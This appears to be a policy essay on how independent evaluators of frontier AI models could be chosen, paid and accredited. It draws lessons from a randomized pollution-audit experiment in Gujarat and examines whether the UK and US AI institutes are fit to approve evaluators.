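- Scale's approval to test frontier models lapses on the day of the sale. This has to include the models of Meta's competitors, because the conflict affects them as well.
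- The accreditor reviews the new ownership within a fixed time and decides what work Scale can still do.
- Scale adds a note about the change of ownership to any report it issued while the sale was under discussion.

Scale could have kept writing chemistry questions for the institute, as long as someone else selected the final set and ran the models.

Without such a rule, "independent" may mean very little. Meta signed the White House accord, which doesn't define independence, so it could apparently name Scale as its evaluator and still keep its promise.

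### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit no longer chooses or pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which also certified the auditors. Each four-person team needed scientific or engineering qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

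Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

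- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

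Near the end of the second year, the checkers also visited a sample of factories under the old system. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, they counted the readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| Readings just inside the limit | Old system | New system |
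|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the checkers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for these particles, while the checkers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the experiment.

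The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had less reason to clean up. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

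The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300. They couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because each factory got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned the bonus at random. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period the auditors might have started colluding with the checkers.

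### What carries over to AI

Certification did not make auditors in Gujarat honest, even though the rules covered their qualifications and auditors who cheated could lose their certificates. An institute that approved Larkfield should therefore also approve the terms on which Larkfield works, including who picks it, pays it and checks a sample of its results.

Random assignment would be less effective in AI because there are so few firms to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 34 audit firms and hundreds of factories in its second year. Suppose only four evaluators can test frontier models for hacking ability, and two of them have a conflict of interest with a particular developer. The other two would each have an equal chance of being picked. If the developer needs an audit every six months, each will audit it about three times in three years. Both will know that they are likely to return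 and that people at the developer may one day hire them.

Frequent changes of evaluator would also be expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year if a client takes a lot of work to get to know, and a frontier developer surely does.

Repeat checks should transfer better to AI evaluation, although checking one report in five would be too few. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of being checked, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 96% chance of being checked at least once. An AI evaluator that wrote three reports a year would have only about a 50% chance. But with only three reports, an institute could rerun part of the testing behind each one.

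Copying the accuracy bonus would be risky. Gujarat's checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same procedures, so a large gap between their readings probably meant that the auditor was wrong. In AI testing, a gap could also mean that the checker was less thorough. If Larkfield got a model to capture 40 flags and a less thorough checker got it to capture 12, Larkfield would lose a bonus for agreement despite doing the better job. An institute could instead reward evaluators for finding faults it had planted, since it would already know the right answer.

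Honest reports also have little effect unless someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about 10% of the factories that filed audit reports. No US federal agency has a comparable record of penalising AI developers. Better reports might still influence customers, insurers and boards, but of the Gujarat results, AI policymakers should be least confident of repeating the fall in pollution.

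### A clearinghouse to assign and pay evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a proposal similar to the Gujarat reform. This federal body would oversee auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer.

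Under this scheme, Larkfield would no longer need to please a developer to win its next job. A new firm could also enter the market without contacts at a developer. One of the proposal's aims is steady funding for such firms.

Audit fees could be far less than frontier developers spend on training models. The low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit with moderate assurance is $1 million. At that price, auditing six developers twice a year would cost $12 million, or $24 million if a second firm repeated all the work.

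Other drawbacks might matter more to developers. They would have to open their systems to a firm they hadn't chosen, and perhaps to a new one every few years. Brundage and colleagues mention the worry that an auditor shared by several AI companies could pass information between them. Developers also could no longer pick the specialist who best understood their models.

Because joining would be voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, or leave after getting one. Gujarat's factories did not have that choice about their auditor. A law could require membership, or customers and insurers could insist on it.

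The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of politicians. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. An official who chose auditors by hand could assign a strict auditor to a company the government disliked and a lenient one to a company it favored. A public lottery among qualified auditors would make this harder.

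Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes that an independent non-profit run the pooled fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This should also reduce the antitrust risk that competitors can face when they pool money. The fund would need clear criteria for who counts as an independent assessor, such as a record of adversarially testing AI systems and good internal security. The non-profit could start without an act of Congress, but it would have even less power than a federal body to make a reluctant developer take part.

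### Disclosure, cooling-off and limits on income

Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would help even if developers kept choosing their evaluators. Auditing firms would list their financial and advisory ties in a public register. People who moved between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company under audit, and other team members would disclose theirs.

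The rules would also separate auditing from other services. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited honestly. Andersen was also checking work it had helped to design. Desai warns of the same problem in AI, where a firm might design a developer's safety controls and then assess them.

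Strict independence rules would disqualify many of the most knowledgeable people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left a developer could advise on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, while someone else led the audit.

A limit on income from any one client would be especially hard to meet. Other professions often consider a client too important once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If Larkfield worked only for six frontier developers and earned the same from each, each would supply about 17% of its income, which is over both limits. Larkfield could find other work, perhaps testing chatbots for banks, or an accreditor could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues accept AI may need. They also wanted the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors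 that don't rely on the company being audited.

### Legal protection

An evaluator that reports bad news may also be sued. At an October 2024 workshop summarised by Stanford HAI, many speakers wanted "safe harbours", rules that protect good-faith testers from legal action. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing law covered tests of software security but needed to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

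Evaluators were still asking for this protection in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. Under its proposal, a developer could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy, security and public safety.

A safe harbour of this kind protects Larkfield from the developer. The June federal draft would instead have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits by most victims of a catastrophe. Lawmakers could grant the first protection without the second. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. Limiting safe harbours in this way requires some agreement on what good practice is, which an institute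 could help to reach.

A safe harbour can't make a developer invite an evaluator back. To address this, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Larkfield might then report that it couldn't rule out a high risk because the developer had refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards. This would discourage developers from refusing, provided that Larkfield could publish that finding.

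### The dispute over effective altruism

Some critics argue that today's evaluators are too close to one another, whoever pays them. Curi reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the companies they would be policing and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing testing groups too closely tied to the leading developers.

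The most specific complaint is about METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging models.

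METR's reply deals reasonably well with money and partly with timing. A disclosure rule would also require disclosure of when the discussions about the board seat began, since the prospect of a post can influence someone before the appointment. An ordinary recusal rule would keep the investigator away from work on OpenAI from the start of those discussions.

The reply doesn't address the complaint about beliefs, and it is hard to see how any reply could. Ties to a developer would tend to make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI is very dangerous might make it too quick to raise the alarm. An accreditor would be unwise to ask evaluators what they believe, because almost everyone who understands these models has a view about their dangers. It could instead run blind trials that include models with no planted fault, to see whether an evaluator reports dangers in those too.

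As another safeguard, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests that each developer bring in several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. METR could work alongside a contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients and has no obvious link to effective altruism. If both reported the same danger, critics would find it harder to attribute the finding to the movement.

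Some alternatives would create worse conflicts of interest. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Each reviewer would benefit from a competitor's bad result and would need access to that competitor's secrets to carry out the review.

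## Are the institutes fit to judge evaluators?

The UK and US institutes already have testers and access to models, whereas nobody has yet set up a clearinghouse or a pooled fund to choose and pay evaluators. An approver also needs enough staff, no stake in the outcome and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. The UK institute is much better placed than the US one financially and politically, but both test models themselves, which makes it awkward for them to accredit other testers.

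### Money and people

The US institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That puts the UK budget at roughly $80 million. If an employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and an office, the US budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK budget would pay for about 270, but it also has to cover grants and computing.

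The gap is likely to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the UK institute another £120 million, partly for developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last.

Suppose an institute reviewed ten evaluators twice a year. The hours below are rough assumptions, except those for the visit, which are copied from NIST's visit to SysTest, the voting-machine laboratory.

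| Task | Hours per review | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evaluator's methods, records and a sample of transcripts | 160 | 3,200 |
| Watch its staff run tests (eight people for three days) | 190 | 3,800 |
| Rerun a sample of its tests | 160 | 3,200 |
| Write the report and deal with objections | 80 | 1,600 |
| Build and mark one small blind trial a year for all ten | | 1,400 |
| Total | | 13,200 |

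At 1,600 working hours per person, that is about eight people. Managers, lawyers and staff to handle applications might bring the number to 12, at a cost of $3.6 million.

The reviews would also incur computing costs. If each review reran 100 attempts at 100 million tokens each, and a million tokens cost $5, the reruns would cost $50,000 per review and $1 million a year, bringing the cost of the whole programme to $4.6 million. That is 46% of the US institute's budget but about 6% of the UK institute's. Even at twice the cost, the UK institute could probably manage it, while the US institute would have almost no money left for anything else.

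Accreditors normally charge the firms they assess, so fees could cover some of the cost. But if ten evaluators shared the full cost, each would owe $460,000 a year, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for one limited-assurance audit. A small firm like Larkfield, the invented hacking tester, might not afford it.

The estimate is most sensitive to pay. Developers want to hire the same people who can judge a capability test. If an institute had to spend $1 million to keep each of them, 12 reviewers would cost more than the US institute's entire budget. People have already left the US institute, according to ABC News.

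### Testing models and judging testers

ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, bars them from offering the kinds of services they accredit, such as testing, and from consulting for the firms they assess. An accreditor that also sold tests would be judging its competitors, and would tend to regard its own way of testing as the right one. If it had advised a firm, it would be judging its own advice.

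The first of these problems is mild for the two institutes because neither sells tests, but the second is serious. If Larkfield elicited far more capability from a model than one of them had, that institute's staff would have to approve a firm that had shown their own elicitation was poor. They might do so gladly, but an accreditation scheme shouldn't depend on that.

The third problem already exists at both institutes. The UK institute supplies evaluators with software and guidance, pays some of them and does research with others. NIST describes the US institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The US institute would also find it hard to refuse approval to Scale AI, its research partner.

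The standard does let another part of the same organisation do the testing, if the accreditor has its own managers and staff and can protect its decisions from outside influence. NIST, for example, calibrates instruments for customers, while its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits private calibration laboratories. NVLAP could therefore accredit AI evaluators, and the US institute could lend it specialists and build the models for blind trials. In Britain, UKAS could be the accreditor, much as Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest. UKAS would be more separate from the UK institute than NVLAP would be from the US one, because UKAS is a company outside government, whereas NVLAP and the US institute both answer to the head of NIST, who is currently also the institute's acting director.

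Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could also be partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu's critique of Executive Order 14409 for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using them as outside assessors. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the classified hacking standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres' contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

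These centres could assess evaluators as well as evaluation standards. They would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them.

Whichever body they partnered with, the institutes would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The AI Security Institute recently expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. If the institute helped to approve an evaluator whose reports kept embarrassing Google DeepMind, the company could let the agreement lapse. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and there is no sign that the companies attached conditions. But the credits could be worth more than the institute's extra £120 million, so ministers have a reason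 to stay on good terms with both companies.

### Political control of the US institute

The US institute lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the vacancy, reported that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but if the suspicion is correct, officials could also reject an evaluator for its ties to a company they dislike.

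The White House has become more involved in the institute's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited six months earlier to co-manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The accounts differ in detail and all rely on unnamed people, but they come from different sources and describe the same shift.

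ABC News reports an argument that being closer to the President could bring the US institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help it build capacity. But an evaluator approved through the White House would find it hard to convince foreign customers, or the next administration, that it had earned the approval on merit.

### What the institute may publish

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, again citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, and the institute was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that many agencies were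 contributing to the President's AI agenda.

Members of both parties took the report seriously. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers. Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports and why the institute had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

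By November the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong, because several documents came out after June:

| Published after the reported pause | Subject |
|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, July | A Chinese model's hacking ability and safeguards |
| Practices for control incidents, October | Guidance for organisations that run AI agents |
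| Draft on measuring uplift, November | Guidance for evaluators |

Both assessments concern Chinese models that anyone can download. This would fit a narrower restriction that lets the institute publish guidance and criticise foreign models but not report on unreleased American ones. Four documents are too few to prove that such a rule exists. The institute may also be publishing less about Chinese models. Khanna cites reports that it no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the administration instructed it to study both in its AI plan.

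A restriction like this would be worse for an approver of evaluators than a small budget. If the institute found that Larkfield's tests seriously understated an American model's hacking ability, it couldn't explain why they had failed without revealing something about the model. It might have to stay silent, and Larkfield's clients would go on trusting the firm.

In August, the Commerce Department also removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who listed NIST among the bodies the department oversees. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) adds that the new version omits a commitment to independent review of methodologies, much like the review an institute's own methods would need if it approved evaluators. Both letters are mainly about the census, and neither cites interference with AI testing.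 But the policy covers the whole department, so an institute employee who came under pressure would now have fewer explicit rules to cite.

The latest name change is weak evidence of interference, because NASA is also changing its wording under the same presidential order, as shown in *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026.

The White House may also give some of the work to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that body wrote the standards for evaluators, the US institute could end up applying rules that the evaluators' clients had written.

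### Would an independent agency be better?

The usual American way to protect a job from political pressure is to give it to a commission whose members the President can't easily dismiss. In the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court rulings have weakened this option. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to interpret unclear laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. *Slaughter* arose from the President's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect neutral technical oversight by independent agencies to be "significantly eroded" as a result.

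*Slaughter* changes little for the US institute, whose director never had protection from dismissal. The director works for the Commerce Secretary, and the job is insecure, as Burns's four days in it show. The ruling matters because it weakens the obvious remedy, which is for Congress to move the approval of evaluators to a new commission. The commissioners might be no safer than Burns was. The clearinghouse would face the same difficulty if the President could dismiss the people who ran it.

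*Loper Bright* would matter if Congress passed a vague licensing law. Under the "adequate to ensure" test in the federal proposals, a rejected evaluator could ask a court to decide what "adequate" means, and the judge would not have to accept the licensing office's reading. Courts would still give agencies considerable deference on questions of fact, such as whether a firm missed three planted faults out of ten. So a law that set measurable conditions would be fairer to applicants and harder to overturn.

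### Political control of the UK institute

The UK institute isn't independent either. It is a directorate of a government department, so a minister can change its priorities or budget without new legislation. Its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This double role may help ministers understand test results, but a body that approves evaluators would do better to keep people who advise ministers on AI policy out of decisions about individual evaluators.

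So far the institute seems to speak freely. On 30 November it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is only a modest test, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave Parliament a similar warning the same day. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed a company whose investment the government wanted.

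### What the institutes would bring

Government testers can learn things about weapons and cyberattacks that no private accreditor can. An accreditor without that knowledge might approve an evaluator whose chemistry questions cover only dangers described in every textbook. The US institute works with defence and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, according to NIST, although its own evaluations are supposed to be unclassified.

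But the US institute may not be free to use what it learns. Budd points out that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. The institute would therefore need the NSA's cooperation to check evaluators against those assessments, even if it told each firm only whether it had passed or failed.

Neither institute has to please customers, so neither faces the pressure that distorted credit ratings. But their governments have commercial aims. NIST expects the US institute to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The British funding came in a package meant to attract investors and support domestic AI firms. The US institute might be tempted to favour American evaluators, and the UK institute might be tempted to approve enough firms to make the market look healthy.

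Developers also respect the institutes. OpenAI has called for policymakers to strengthen the US institute and give it more money. This respect should make developers more willing to accept an institute's view of an evaluator. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence that the institute is strict, because a company might also support a lenient tester.

### Who would check the institutes?

Laboratory accreditors check one another. A team from other countries' accreditors visits, reads the files and watches assessors at work, then returns every few years. Accreditors that pass can join an international arrangement whose members accept one another's accreditations. UKAS and NVLAP both belong to it.

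Mutual recognition between accreditation bodies is a strong practical reason to let them issue the accreditations. If UKAS accredited Larkfield's hacking tests under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, NVLAP would already have a basis for treating the accreditation as equivalent to its own. An institute that issued its own approvals would have to build that recognition from scratch. A regulator can still refuse a foreign accreditation, however. The visiting assessors may also know a lot about laboratories but little about AI, so each team would need at least one member who could tell a good capability test from a bad one.

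The institutes' technical work also needs checking, and they could start with results they already have. Both have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found that the two models are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the US institute had reached a very different estimate, outside scientists could look for the reason in the prompts, tools and computing budgets, as the institutes did after their joint exercise in November 2024. Evaluators would have good reason to distrust a blind trial designed by institutes that couldn't explain such a difference.

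An approver's criteria should also be public, so that a rejected firm can see what it failed and others can see whether the approver treats firms equally. The American government has a poor recent record on this. In September it agreed to a settlement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents about the secret framework for testing models, but it then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Liu's proposal, by contrast, would have NIST publish the qualifications that "trusted partners" need for early access to models. NIST could likewise publish criteria for evaluators without revealing secret test questions.

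ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditors to have an appeals process, and SysTest's dispute with NIST shows why. Appeals are harder when the evidence is secret. If Larkfield failed a trial based on classified tasks, it couldn't see which answers it had got wrong. A panel of outside experts with security clearances could review those answers on its behalf. A simpler rule would be that no evaluator can lose its approval on secret evidence alone. The institute would have to reproduce the failure on an unclassified test, which might delay action against a bad evaluator but would expose errors in the secret test.

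The UK and US institutes could recognise each other's technical findings about evaluators even though their mandates differ. They still worked together in July, a month after the reported pause, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Recognition could begin with hacking and biological and chemical weapons, which both institutes study. It would be harder for the UK institute's tests of whether a model sabotages its users' work, because the US institute's published mandate doesn't mention this kind of testing.

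Neither institute should accept the other's findings without evidence. An agreement could require each to share the full results of its blind trials and let the other watch a sample of its visits. It should also let either side suspend recognition if the other loses the freedom to report what it finds. At present the US institute has more reason than the UK one to be concerned about that clause. The UK institute couldn't safely rely on an American finding that Larkfield is competent if the White House could have stopped the US institute from saying otherwise.
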